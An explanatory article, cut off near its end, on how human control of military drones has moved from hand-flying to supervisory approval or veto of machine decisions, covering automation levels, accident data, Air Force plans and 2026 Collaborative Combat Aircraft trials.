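# Human Supervision of Military Drones: From Remote Piloting to Approving or Denying Machine Decisions

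## What direct control and supervisory control ask of an operator

A military drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no crew aboard. Some drones carry only cameras and other sensors, some carry weapons, and some are weapons themselves. People control them over a data link from the ground, a ship or another aircraft. Under direct control, an operator steers continuously with a stick and throttle, much as a pilot in a cockpit would. Under supervisory control, the operator gives a computer goals or tasks, watches how it carries them out, and steps in occasionally.

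Since the early 2000s, armed forces have moved from direct control towards supervision. A pilot once found the target, aimed and fired, but a supervisor may instead look at a target that a computer has proposed and either allow the strike or stop it. Whether the supervisor can catch a machine's mistake depends on what they can see, how much time they have, and what happens if they do nothing. The terms used to describe this work come from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, and many are older than the armed drone.

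### Three loops, one inside another

A drone on a mission needs several kinds of control at once. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, describe three nested control loops. (A control loop is a repeating cycle: measure where things stand, compare that with where they ought to be, correct, measure again.)

The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable. It requires small, constant corrections at a pace set by aerodynamics, and a human who makes them relies on trained reflex. The next loop is navigation, which gets the aircraft along its route, brings it to a target at the right time and keeps it out of no-fly zones and away from enemy defences. The outermost loop manages the mission and the payload, which is whatever the aircraft carries, such as cameras, radar or missiles. This work consists of reading the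 sensors and deciding how to respond to what they show. A monitoring loop alongside these three tracks the health of the aircraft's systems, and a busy operator checks it only now and then.

The outer loops depend on the inner ones, because a drone that stalls will not reach its next waypoint and a drone that crashes cannot complete its mission. An operator who flies by hand therefore has to put stability first, and this takes so much attention that little is left for navigation and the mission. Cummings and colleagues cite numerous crashes of the Predator, an early American armed drone, as examples of what happens when operators become overloaded or attend to the wrong loop.

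There is a strong case for automating the inner loops first, because this frees the most attention and they are the easiest to automate. In a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Mary Cummings ranked human work from skills through rules and knowledge to expertise. She said engineers can automate skills fairly easily if they have good sensors, but the work gets harder to automate along the scale, especially where expertise has to cope with great uncertainty. Keeping an aircraft level is a skill, while judging whether the men beside a truck are soldiers or farmers takes expertise under great uncertainty.

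Research practice followed the same order. Cummings and colleagues compared eight set-ups from earlier experiments on controlling one or more unmanned aircraft, and found that every one had automated the innermost loop, without the experimenters discussing it. Navigation ranged from fully manual to fully automatic, and no set-up left mission management entirely to the machine. The pattern is clear, although these were all simulations and Cummings and colleagues estimated the degree of automation afterwards, from studies with other purposes. They also thought that culture, more than technology, kept people hand-flying drones in 2007, since every drone then in service could fly itself but some organisations still insisted that a human "fly" it.

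### What a supervisor does, and needs to know

Thomas Sheridan, the engineer behind much of this vocabulary, defined supervisory control in 1992 as a process in which a human operator intermittently sends commands to a computer and receives feedback from it, while the computer connects the operator to the thing under control. Because the interaction is intermittent, a supervisor can step away for a while, unlike a pilot with a stick, who has to close the inner control loop personally.

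The boundary between direct and supervisory control is blurred. Cummings and colleagues counted every drone in the US inventory in 2007 as under supervisory control to some degree, including the Predator with its crew of two, and modern aircraft nearly always have a computer between the operator's controls and the control surfaces. But the work feels very different at each end of the range. Olson and Wuennenberg's *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* contrasts the Predator, which its pilot flew by stick and rudder, with the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that its operator can fly by hand only to a limited extent.

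In Sheridan's model, as Olson and Wuennenberg describe it, two computers connect the operator to the aircraft. One displays information and takes the operator's entries, and the other turns those entries into movements of the control surfaces. When the operator enters a new waypoint and altitude, for example, the second computer works out how to get there. This arrangement saves labour, but it also limits what the operator knows about the flight to what the first computer displays.

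Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five roles, which *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists in their usual order: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Suppose a commander orders a drone onto a new route. The operator plans by choosing between a new heading and a new set of waypoints, and by working out which display will show whether the change has worked. The operator then teaches the system by entering the instructions, monitors it, and intervenes if something goes wrong. On a highly automated aircraft, intervening may require reprogramming because there is no control stick. Afterwards the operator learns something about how the system behaves and plans better next time. Chen and colleagues add that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and teaching were.

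The research that Olson and Wuennenberg review suggests that monitoring is harder than it sounds. Operators of automated aircraft look at the display that should confirm what they expect, rather than scanning all the instruments. If they miss a wrong behaviour in that first check, just after entering a command, they may find it hard to detect later. Actions that the operator didn't ask for are especially hard to spot. In airliners, for example, a change to the horizontal route can also alter the vertical profile. A ground station may also keep much of its information in menus that are out of view, so the operator has to know what to look for and where to find it.

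The two jobs also require different knowledge. Someone flying by hand corrects errors, such as a nose too high or a speed too low, and mainly needs to know attitude, altitude and airspeed. A supervisor can leave those to the autopilot but has to understand the software's goal, which mode it is in, how it performs the task and whether the result matches what was intended. When supervisors lose this understanding, their situation awareness declines, and they no longer know what is happening around the vehicle, what it means or what is likely to happen next. At the 2018 workshop, Cummings described a small experiment in which supervisory control helped in normal conditions but could slow people down in a simulated accident, although even there it did no worse than manual control.

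### Ten levels of automation

Between steering everything and steering nothing lie many possible divisions of labour. The best-known list of them comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, did not expect to have fully autonomous machines for such work, and wanted a way to get part of the benefit without them. They set out ten levels, which most writers now cite in a shortened form. In paraphrase:

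| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and every action |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking it up or doing something else |
| 5 | Suggests one option and carries it out if the human approves | Saying yes (management by consent) |
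| 6 | Announces an action and carries it out after a limited time | Saying no before the time is up (management by exception) |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Hearing about it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its program so determines | Hearing what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

For weapons, the most important line on this scale is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens unless a person acts, but at level 6 the machine proceeds unless a person stops it, and from level 7 the person has no say in that decision. Cummings and colleagues use a condensed version that groups levels 4 and 5 as consent, treats level 6 as exception, and puts all higher levels in one category.

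The short list leaves out much of the 1978 table, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues revisited in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). The table ran to three pages and broke each level into smaller acts: requesting options, getting them, selecting one, approving it, starting it, and telling the human what was done. Arrows showed which party's act made the other's possible. At level 6 in the original, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas in the short version the human has a "restricted time" to veto. These are quite different situations for the operator, but both count as level 6. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the table had no "stop" function, even though stopping the machine is the human's only role at that level.

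The 1978 table was also meant to describe only "a single elemental decisive step", as its title says, meaning one choice and its execution, but later researchers applied it to whole systems. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. Cummings told the 2018 workshop about engineering students who hear of a "level five" and try to design to it, even though a single mission uses several levels, depending on the function and the phase of flight.

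Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form a proper ranking. A computer that narrows the choice to a few options (level 3) may already have settled the matter if the human has no other way of learning what the options were, even though level 3 seems to give the computer little power. Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes a related complaint, that a one-dimensional scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. Shneiderman would measure the two separately and aim for a high degree of both. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) still used the scale to classify software for analysing data.

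### Four functions that can be automated separately

Sheridan and two psychologists proposed one fix in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The paper splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each.

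On an armed drone, acquiring information means choosing where to point the camera. Analysis means picking out an object in the image and labelling it, for example as a truck with a rocket launcher. Decision means choosing whether to attack it, when and with what weapon. Action means manoeuvring the drone, releasing the weapon and guiding it to the target. A designer might fully automate the camera work and the labelling, keep the decision at level 5, and fully automate the release once the operator has approved the attack.

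In that description, a human makes the central decision, but bases it on a search and a label that software produced. The objection about narrowed options applies fully here, because the operator who approves one truck has not seen the vehicles that the software passed over, or the other interpretations it rejected for the same image. Johnson and colleagues think the four functions are useful but leave out this dependence of each party on what the other has done.

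### Consent, exception and the two "loop" phrases

Under management by consent, the machine acts only after the operator approves. Under management by exception, it acts without waiting for approval unless the operator rejects the action while there is still time to stop it, a period called the veto window.

Olson and Wuennenberg, who take their definitions from the aviation researcher Charles Billings, use collision avoidance to show the difference. Under manual control, a pilot sees the other aircraft and turns. Under what Billings called management by delegation, the operator specifically instructs the automation to handle the task, and then needs to know whether it has accepted the task and when it can no longer perform it. Under management by consent, the drone works out a turn and asks permission, so its designers have to give the operator enough information and time to judge the turn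 before permitting it. Under management by exception, the drone turns without asking, and the operator can intervene afterwards if the turn was bad.

That last case differs from level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the veto comes before the action, though both are called management by exception. The difference is small for a turn, because the operator can turn the aircraft back, but large for a weapon. A veto before launch prevents the attack, whereas an intervention after launch works only if the weapon can still receive and carry out an order to break off.

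In experiments, each arrangement has worked better than the other in some tasks. Cummings and colleagues accept management by exception for jobs such as shutting down a reactor that is close to going critical, where time is very short and the risk is high. They call it potentially dangerous in military command, where the situation is uncertain and depends on what other people intend. A mistake is also more serious in military command, because a needless strike kills people, while a needless reactor shutdown loses some electricity.

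Public debate mostly uses a simpler pair of phrases. A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until the human does, and "on the loop" if the human watches and can override it. The phrases correspond roughly to consent and exception. They are useful but too coarse to describe a real aircraft, because they do not specify which loop. In the set-up that Cummings and colleagues drew from an experiment with Tomahawk cruise missiles, the human was out of the stability and navigation loops, which were fully automatic, but in the mission loop, where decisions required the operator's consent. A drone can fly itself from take-off to landing and still need a person's approval to fire, while another could be flown by hand and carry a defensive system that fires on its own. Legal definitions of autonomous weapons therefore depend on who selects and attacks the target, not on whether the drone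 can fly itself.

Terms like "on the loop" also don't specify how much time or information the operator has. An operator is on the loop whether they have two seconds to object or two minutes. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, similarly argues that staying in the loop is a matter of degree for pilots and air traffic controllers, and that the debate is about which level of automation to use.

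### One strike, three ways

In an invented example, a drone is searching a stretch of country road for a truck carrying a rocket launcher. Commanders have authorised an attack on the truck. The table describes the mission under three arrangements.

| Step | Flown by hand | Under consent | Under exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The pilot steers along the road while a second crew member points the camera. They know where they have looked. | The operator marks an area and a type of target, and the drone flies the pattern. The operator knows the plan and the drone's position. | As under consent, but the operator also sets the conditions under which the drone may attack. |
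| Detection | One of the crew notices a truck on the video. They have seen the other traffic too. | The software flags a truck and sends an image, a location and a label. The operator does not know what it passed over. | The same alert arrives. The operator may be looking at something else. |
| Identification | The crew circles, watches who comes and goes, and compares the truck with the intelligence. | The operator checks the label against the image and can ask for another pass. | The operator can make the same check, if there is time. |
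| Decision | The crew decides to fire, within its orders. | The drone proposes a strike and waits. The operator knows that nothing will happen without a yes. | The drone announces a strike and starts a countdown. The operator has to know that it is running. |
| Attack | The pilot lines up the aircraft and fires. | The drone positions itself and fires after the yes. | The drone positions itself and fires when the countdown ends. |
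| Afterwards | The crew watches the impact and knows what led to it. | The operator compares the result with what the drone proposed. | The operator reviews the result, and may be learning of the strike for the first time. |

The crew that flies by hand knows the most about the truck, because its members did the searching themselves. But the pilot also has to keep the aircraft in the air, and a gust or a warning light at the wrong moment takes attention away from the truck. The crew can still misidentify the truck, even though its members have watched the evidence build up.

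By the time a request for consent appears, the software has already chosen where to look, what to flag and what to call it. The operator then has a short time to work out what a crew flying the drone by hand would have learned over many minutes. Olson and Wuennenberg warn that informed consent may be difficult to provide under time pressure. An operator can also approve a request without checking anything, and the system will still record an approval.

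The same drone can fly the same pattern with the same camera and recognition software under either consent or exception. The difference may be a single setting at the decision step, but it changes the consequences of a moment's distraction. Suppose the veto window under exception is 20 seconds, and the operator spends the first 12 on a fuel warning from another drone. Eight seconds remain to notice the countdown, open the image, judge whether the object on the truck is a launcher or a load of pipes, and press the button. If the operator needs ten seconds for the image alone, the strike goes ahead as if the operator had approved it. Under consent, the same distraction would delay the strike, and the truck might escape.

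## How flying tasks passed from the operator to the aircraft

American drone crews first flew by hand, and more than twenty years later the move to supervision is still incomplete. Computers took over balance first and route-following soon after. Landing took much longer, and on the large armed drones now in US service a person still decides when to fire. The order also varied between services. While Air Force pilots were landing Predators by hand, a small Army drone was landing itself and the Global Hawk was flying whole missions from a stored plan.

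### Flying the Predator through a satellite

A Predator pilot sat in a ground station and flew the aircraft with a stick, a throttle and rudder pedals. A sensor operator sat beside the pilot and worked the camera and the laser that marked targets. The aircraft loitered at about 80 knots and could stay up for 22 hours. An intelligence coordinator later joined the crew to help handle the growing amount of information from elsewhere.

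According to the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), pilots could fly the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, in three ways: by hand, in semi-autonomous flight that they monitored, or on a pre-programmed route. A pilot might therefore supervise the autopilot on the way to a target and fly by hand on arrival.

Distance made hand-flying difficult by delaying the video and the pilot's corrections. Within about 100 miles of its base, a Predator could use a direct radio link, but beyond that its signals went through a communications satellite nearly 36,000 kilometres up. The video travelled up to the satellite and down to the pilot, and the pilot's correction made the same trip in reverse, which took radio waves about half a second in total. Compressing the video and relaying it through ground networks typically stretched the delay to between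 one and two seconds.

A delay of a second and a half hardly matters when the pilot is choosing a heading for the next half hour, but it matters a great deal near a runway. At 80 knots an aircraft covers about 60 metres in that time, and if it is sinking at three metres a second it loses more than four metres of height. If the pilot sees the nose drop and pulls back on the stick, nothing seems to happen, so the pilot pulls harder. Both corrections then take effect one after the other, and the nose rises too far. The pilot pushes it down, but that correction is late as well. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, and close to the ground the aircraft doesn't have enough height for it to die out.

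The Air Force dealt with the delay by using two crews. A launch-and-recovery crew near the runway handled takeoff and landing over the direct radio link. A mission crew, sometimes thousands of miles away, controlled the aircraft by satellite for the rest of the flight. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), which replaced the 2009 plan, calls this remote split operations and lists its advantages: fewer people to house and protect near the fighting, and more aircraft available for missions. The arrangement also required a second cockpit and a second set of pilots, largely because nobody could safely land by hand over a satellite link.

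Operators flew by hand less each year while en route. Sibley, Coyne and Morrison (2014), in *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems*, describe operators who manage a mission on a map and plot waypoints for the autopilot. The operators' displays still included instruments for flying by hand, such as the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level. Sibley and colleagues could not say what use this instrument was to an operator who flew by waypoints.

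### Accidents and human error

Accidents were another reason to automate flying tasks. Investigators often found that the crew had contributed to the loss of a drone, although estimates of how often this happened vary with the aircraft and with who did the counting. Sibley and colleagues cite human causes in about 68% of mishaps but give no sample size. They attribute many of these mishaps to extremes of workload, lapses in situation awareness, and poor displays that left operators unsure what the automation was doing.

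One of their two references for the 68% is *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004), by Kevin Williams of the Federal Aviation Administration. Williams analyzed Army, Navy and Air Force records separately for each aircraft type. Human factors played a part in about a fifth of the accidents for one type and about two thirds for the Predator, which had the highest share but a sample of only 15 accidents. The often-quoted figure is therefore the top of a range, not an average. For most types, mechanical and electrical failures caused more accidents than people did.

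In a larger study, Anthony Tvaryanas and two colleagues (2006) classified 221 US military drone mishaps from 1994 to 2003. They found human causes related to operations in about 60% of them, a share that fell between those of the other studies. The share was about 79% in the Air Force and 39% in the Army.

A comparison of two Army drones in Williams's review suggests that landing had a lot to do with accidents involving human factors. The Hunter needed an external pilot, who stood beside the runway, watched the aircraft and landed it with a hand-held control box. This is difficult because left and right are reversed when the aircraft flies towards the pilot. Human factors contributed to 15 of the Hunter's 32 accidents, and nearly half of those 15 were landing errors. The Shadow was launched from a catapult and landed automatically, and human factors contributed to 5 of its 24 accidents.

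The comparison favours automatic landing, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they appear because the samples are small and the aircraft differed in other ways. Investigators also record a bad landing as human error if a pilot was in control, but as equipment failure if a landing system was. Automating a task will therefore lower the share of accidents attributed to human error even if the number of crashes stays the same.

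The share of crashes caused by pilot error can also rise without pilots making more mistakes. Suppose a fleet has ten crashes in a year, six from pilot error and four from engine failure. If mechanics fix the engines and prevent two crashes, pilot error accounts for six of the remaining eight, and its share rises from 60% to 75%. Comparing accidents per flying hour on the same aircraft before and after automation would be much better evidence.

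### The Global Hawk and the 155-knot taxi

The Global Hawk, which can fly at 60,000 feet for 28 hours, automated much more of the flying than the Predator. Its operators command it with a keyboard and mouse, and it takes off, follows its route and lands according to a mission plan that planners prepare and load in advance.

Automating flight control did not eliminate the crew. In 2009 the U.S. Air Force still listed two pilots for each Global Hawk, one for the mission and one for launch and recovery, plus a sensor operator, a quality-control manager and a communications technician. The pilots checked that the aircraft was following the plan and changed the plan when necessary, rather than steering in the ordinary sense.

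A mistake made long before take-off could now cause an accident. In December 1999 a Global Hawk landed at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and the crew commanded it to taxi. The mission plan set a taxi speed of 155 knots at one waypoint. According to Williams's review, a fault in the automated planning software had inserted that speed, and the crew did not know about it. The aircraft accelerated as programmed, could not make the next turn and ran off the paved surface, collapsing its nose gear.

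A pilot taxiing by hand chooses the speed from moment to moment and can see or feel when it is too high, so no such pilot would taxi at 155 knots. In the Global Hawk, the speed was one of many entries in a stored plan, and the crew could order the aircraft to taxi without checking the speed. The flight controls then worked correctly. A software limit rejecting any taxi speed above, say, 30 knots would have caught the error, but only if a designer had anticipated it.

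The crew, expecting a slow taxi, also had only seconds to notice the acceleration, recognise that it was not a normal manoeuvre, and find and send the right command before the turn. In Sheridan's terms, the failure began in planning, and the crew would have had to make up for it in monitoring.

The accident shows that human error remains when pilots no longer fly the aircraft by hand, but the errors are made by planners, programmers and whoever checks their work. One accident is too little evidence to conclude that preprogrammed flight is more dangerous than hand-flying. Williams had only three Global Hawk accidents to count, and this was the only one with a human-factors cause.

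### Automatic landing comes to the Reaper

By 2009 the U.S. Air Force wanted the Reaper to land itself too. Most accidents happen during take-off and landing, as they do for crewed aircraft. To speed up the work, the Air Force proposed dividing it into three stages: a limited automatic landing, then a full version with backup systems, and finally one that met a common military standard for precision approaches. It hoped to demonstrate an automatic landing in the 2010 financial year and put the limited version into service in 2011.

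Those dates depended on funding, and the plan listed other obstacles: several programmes had to deliver their parts on coordinated schedules, engineers were designing some components while others were still changing, and the manufacturer had limited capacity. In 2014 the Air Force still described separate launch-and-recovery crews as its normal way of operating. Its Reaper crews did not begin to use automatic take-off and landing over the satellite link until around the early 2020s. The Army adopted automatic take-off and landing sooner, and its Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator, entered service with both.

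Automatic landing solves the delay problem because the aircraft makes its own corrections. Sensors measure its height and position, and a computer on board moves the control surfaces, all within a fraction of a second. The operator's commands can arrive a second or two late without harm because they are instructions such as "land" or "go around". The faster any inner control loop has to make corrections, the stronger the case for running it on the aircraft.

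With automatic landing, the crew still has to choose the runway, check that it is clear, confirm that the system has the right data and call off the approach if something looks wrong. But they lose practice at landing by hand, which matters if the automatic system fails and there is no nearby crew to take over.

### One pilot, four aircraft

The Air Force saw little reason to assign a pilot to an aircraft for the whole trip if it could fly itself to the target area. A drone might spend several hours flying between its base and that area. Watching one location constantly also meant having two aircraft in the air at times, one on the way and one on station, each with a full crew.

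The Navy also saw the staffing as wasteful. Sibley and colleagues describe a typical team of three for a single drone: a mission commander, an air vehicle operator and a payload operator. An F/A-18E fighter carries one person and can do a wider range of missions. When a drone circled automatically, its air vehicle operator might have nothing to do while the payload operator moved the camera constantly. A quiet mapping flight required the same team as a mission supporting troops under fire, largely because nobody could rule out an emergency.

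In 2009 the U.S. Air Force set out a remedy called multi-aircraft control. New software and displays would let one pilot and four sensor operators run up to four Predators or Reapers at once during what planners called benign operations. The service already had thousands of hours of combat experience with an earlier version. The new version was due by late 2010, and the last seven to ten ground stations produced would come with it if it was funded.

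Four aircraft with separate crews need four pilots and four sensor operators. The new arrangement needed five people instead of eight, a saving of 37.5%, which is close to the plan's estimate of up to 40% fewer operators for transit flights. All of the saving came from navigation, because software could follow a route. The planners kept one person per camera because they could not yet trust software to interpret the images.

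Having each pilot fly several aircraft would have reduced the total workforce only modestly. The Air Force expected to need almost 15,000 people for its drones, including about 1,650 pilots, 1,440 sensor operators, 5,500 maintainers and 5,300 people to process, analyse and distribute what the aircraft collected. Even if every pilot could handle four aircraft all the time, which nobody proposed, the Air Force would save around 1,200 posts, or about 8%. Automating the analysts' work could have saved more, and the Air Force was already looking for ways to automate some of it.

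But the immediate shortage was of pilots. The service was about 100 pilots short in 2009 and needed more than 1,100 crews within three to five years. In the 2012 financial year, it put more aircrew through initial training for drones than for fighters and bombers combined.

In 2014, five years after the first plan, the U.S. Air Force narrowed its ambitions by attaching strict conditions to any near-term use of one crew for several aircraft. The drones would need a high level of autonomy, the airspace had to be free of serious threats, and the crew could not use weapons. Any targets had to be immobile, and the task could not involve watching people or their activities. These conditions left little beyond transit and photographing buildings, and the planners were still asking for a new workstation even for transit.

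The three control loops help explain the conditions. A pilot can let four aircraft follow their routes and check each one occasionally. But once the crew of one aircraft has to follow a moving vehicle or decide whether to fire, the mission loop requires the pilot's continuous attention even if navigation is automated, leaving none for the other three aircraft.

Related research had mixed results. One project, Foxhunt, had small drones cooperate to find targets, anticipate their movements and pass tasks to one another under the direction of a larger "mother ship". It made some progress before the Air Force ended it in 2013 to pursue other goals. Another project produced a prototype display that showed supervisors the status of several aircraft and their missions. A third was developing a library of automated behaviours that a crew could switch on singly or in groups to change the level of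 automation during a flight. In 2014, according to Sibley and colleagues, the US military did not yet use multi-vehicle supervisory control, and researchers were still studying it in simulators.

### Two plans for the human's place

The U.S. Air Force's 2009 plan is best known for its prediction that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions. The Air Force expected advances in artificial intelligence to let drones make combat decisions and act on them within legal and policy limits, without necessarily needing human input.

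Speed was the main argument for this shift. Military writers often describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side has the advantage. The planners expected technology to shorten this cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047. A drone would then act on what it perceived without anything like deliberation.

They also insisted that people would stay in charge. Commanders would set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops. Humans would monitor the operation and could override the system or change its autonomy at any time. The Air Force would extend trust to the machines gradually.

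These two expectations are hard to reconcile. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a light coming on, and far longer to judge a target, so nobody can veto a decision that a machine makes and executes within a microsecond. An override can still stop the rest of a mission or remove a permission before the next attack. The planners' word "monitoring" could mean either a veto before the act or a review after it.

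The prediction came with conditions that later quotations tend to omit. Political and military leaders would first have to decide whether machines should have the power to make lethal decisions, in what circumstances, with what limits, and who would answer for mistakes. The planners wanted that debate to happen soon, so that policy would guide the technology. They also acknowledged the limits of target recognition software in 2009. It usually matched sensor data against templates of expected targets and slowed down as the number of target types and conditions grew, and many of the algorithms dealt only with military equipment. The planners expected automatic target engagement to arrive sometime between 2025 and 2047.

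The 2014 replacement kept much of this programme. The U.S. Air Force still wanted swarms, drones flying alongside crewed aircraft, and one pilot in charge of several machines. It still expected some combat decisions to be needed faster than people could make them, and cited the computerised flight control that pilots had already accepted in modern fighters. These aircraft are aerodynamically unstable, and no human could make corrections quickly enough to keep them in the air, so the flight computer makes them while the pilot decides where to go.

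The analogy works for the innermost loop because engineers can measure whether a flight computer keeps the aircraft under control, but they have no comparable way to measure the choice of a target.

The 2014 planners thought drones might one day be technically able to select and attack targets independently, but they wanted legal, moral and ethical concerns addressed and minimum safeguards set first. Their predecessors had taken roughly the same position. They put more weight on sorting information. They expected the volume of sensor data to grow by more than 5,000%, far beyond what analysts could watch, and wanted onboard software to send back only the important parts. Such software could also search the data and suggest possible targets for people to consider.

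This proposal is less dramatic than a drone that fires by itself, but it may change the supervisor's position just as much. If software on the aircraft discards most of the video before transmission, the operator cannot review what it left out.

### Jamming and the supervisor's veto

The satellite link was slow and vulnerable. In 2009 the Predator and Reaper used unencrypted data links that an enemy could exploit. They relied mainly on commercial satellites, and the U.S. Air Force had to compete with television and telephone companies for capacity. Like most drones, they also navigated by GPS, whose signal is weak enough to jam. The Air Force accepted that no network could guarantee delivery of every message. It wanted to keep crewed aircraft that could strike important targets in case an enemy cut the links or political leaders refused to allow autonomous strikes.

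Over Iraq and Afghanistan, interference with the control link was mostly a theoretical worry because the enemy had little ability to cause it. A well-equipped state could break the link, and a hand-flown drone is useless without it. The U.S. Air Force therefore wanted future drones to keep operating without contact. They would diagnose their own faults, run the pilot's checklist, find their position without GPS, and communicate in short timed bursts that are harder to detect. In one example, the aircraft would report a serious malfunction and leave the pilot to decide whether it should return to base.

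A drone that loses contact can still navigate by following its route or flying home. Weapons are harder to supervise under jamming, which blocks the supervisor's answer as well as the pilot's steering. Under management by consent, a drone that loses its link cannot attack, because no approval can reach it. Under management by exception, the drone receives no message whether the operator is jammed or has no objection, so the attack would go ahead unless the designers had programmed the aircraft to hold fire whenever it lost contact.

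Designers can include that rule, but an enemy who knew about it could stop every attack by jamming the link, which is the weakness autonomy was supposed to remove. Commanders who want drones to keep fighting through jamming have to either give up the veto while the link is down or, before launch, restrict which targets the drones may attack. Communicating in timed bursts causes a milder form of this problem, because a supervisor can stop an action only if a burst falls inside the veto window.

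### Fighter pilots give directives

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) now come closest to the two plans. They are semi-autonomous jet drones meant to fly under the direction of a fighter pilot. The first two types built are General Atomics's YFQ-42A, called Vengeance, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, called Fury. The "Y" marks a prototype.

A fighter pilot cannot fly a second aircraft by hand while flying the first. The U.S. Air Force recognized this in 2014, when it explained that "controlling" an escort drone would not necessarily mean controlling its flight. The pilot would give the drone tasks, as the leader of a four-aircraft formation does with the other three pilots. Those pilots fly their own aircraft and work out how to do what the leader wants, and on a CCA, software has to do both.

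In an early test in October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone standing in for a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The test showed that a pilot alone in a fighter could command a jet drone in flight, but it could not show how a CCA itself would behave.

In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew beside both CCA types for the first time. D'Urso (2026) notes in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the fighter crews did not control the drones on those flights. Flying close together safely is an achievement of the navigation loop. In September, Trevithick (2026) wrote in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that teaming trials were still to come.

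In early October, an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A what the Air Force called high-level tactical directives. The drone's software carried them out, performing dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. According to D'Urso, Anduril had prepared by running the software first against a simulated aircraft, then on real hardware connected to a simulation, and then on the aircraft itself. The Air Force likened the pilot's role to a quarterback's (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

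In the October flight, software handled far more of the control loops than it did on a Predator. The pilot supplied a goal, and the software handled stability, navigation and some of the tactics. But the Air Force described only directives from the pilot to the drone. Approve-or-deny oversight also requires the drone to propose actions for the pilot to judge. A flight with one drone and simulated combat provides little evidence of how well that works, and it doesn't show how a pilot would cope with several drones in a real fight.

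In November CCAs flew together in a "multi-ship" formation for the first time (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). They used Shield AI's Hivemind software to practise air combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft use radar and missiles to fight opponents too far away to see. The flight moved another task into software, that of coordinating the positions of aircraft fighting as a group. A human formation leader coordinates partly by talking to the other pilots and can ask one of them what they are doing, but the leader of a group of drones can know only what the display shows.

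### A crash in the innermost loop

Some of the trouble has come from basic tasks rather than new and difficult ones. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and balance. Weight determines how much lift the wings must produce, and balance, meaning the position of the centre of gravity, determines how strongly the aircraft responds when the controls move the nose up or down. Both change as an aircraft burns fuel or carries different equipment. If the autopilot works from wrong values, it can command a movement that is too large or too small.

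Keeping the aircraft stable is still the easiest control loop to automate, and autopilots do it reliably on thousands of flights. A new design can still have faults in this loop, and a prototype programme exists partly to find them before the aircraft enters service.

In both the YFQ-42A crash and the Global Hawk's taxiing accident, a wrong number caused the aircraft to do the wrong thing. The number at Edwards was a speed in a stored plan, which a careful reader could in principle have found before the flight. The YFQ-42A's autopilot miscalculated the number itself, and a fighter pilot issuing tactical directives would have had little chance of noticing. An order to change formation would not have saved the aircraft.

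Supervisors may be able to catch an error in the mission loop, such as a bad choice of target, if they have the time and the evidence. Errors in the innermost loop happen too quickly and are too hard to see for a supervisor to catch, so testing, backup systems and limits built into the software have to protect against them.

### What is in service and what is on trial

Reports about military drones often don't distinguish between what an aircraft did once in a test and what crews do every day. The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018, and the Reaper is now its main armed drone. Reaper crews routinely use automatic flight along a route, and now also automatic take-off and landing. Each aircraft on a mission still usually has a pilot and a sensor operator, and the crew releases any weapons.

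Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) were still in testing at the end of 2026. Software had flown them in formation and carried out a fighter pilot's directives, and a YFQ-44A had fired a missile in a trial. The Air Force was seeking nearly $1 billion for its first purchases and planned to pair CCAs only with the F-22 at first. D'Urso lists the F-16, F-35A, F-15E and F-15EX as later candidates.

New functions can take a long time to move from successful tests to routine service. The Air Force hoped to field automatic landing on the Reaper by 2011 but did not do so until about a decade later, although landing is a well-defined task and the Army was already doing it automatically. Putting one pilot in charge of several armed aircraft has taken even longer, even though the Air Force was flying combat missions with an early version of this arrangement before 2009.

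## From the machine's proposal to the operator's answer

An operator can approve a strike by pressing one button, but the decision depends on a series of steps that software mostly carries out. Suppose the drone from the earlier example, which is searching a country road for a truck with a rocket launcher, needs the operator's consent to attack.

### From the camera to the weapon

The first step is detection, in which software scans the video for shapes that might be vehicles and keeps the ones that score above a threshold. A low threshold produces more false alarms, and a high one causes the software to miss more vehicles. The operator can look at the image to see whether it contains a vehicle, but cannot check for vehicles the software missed.

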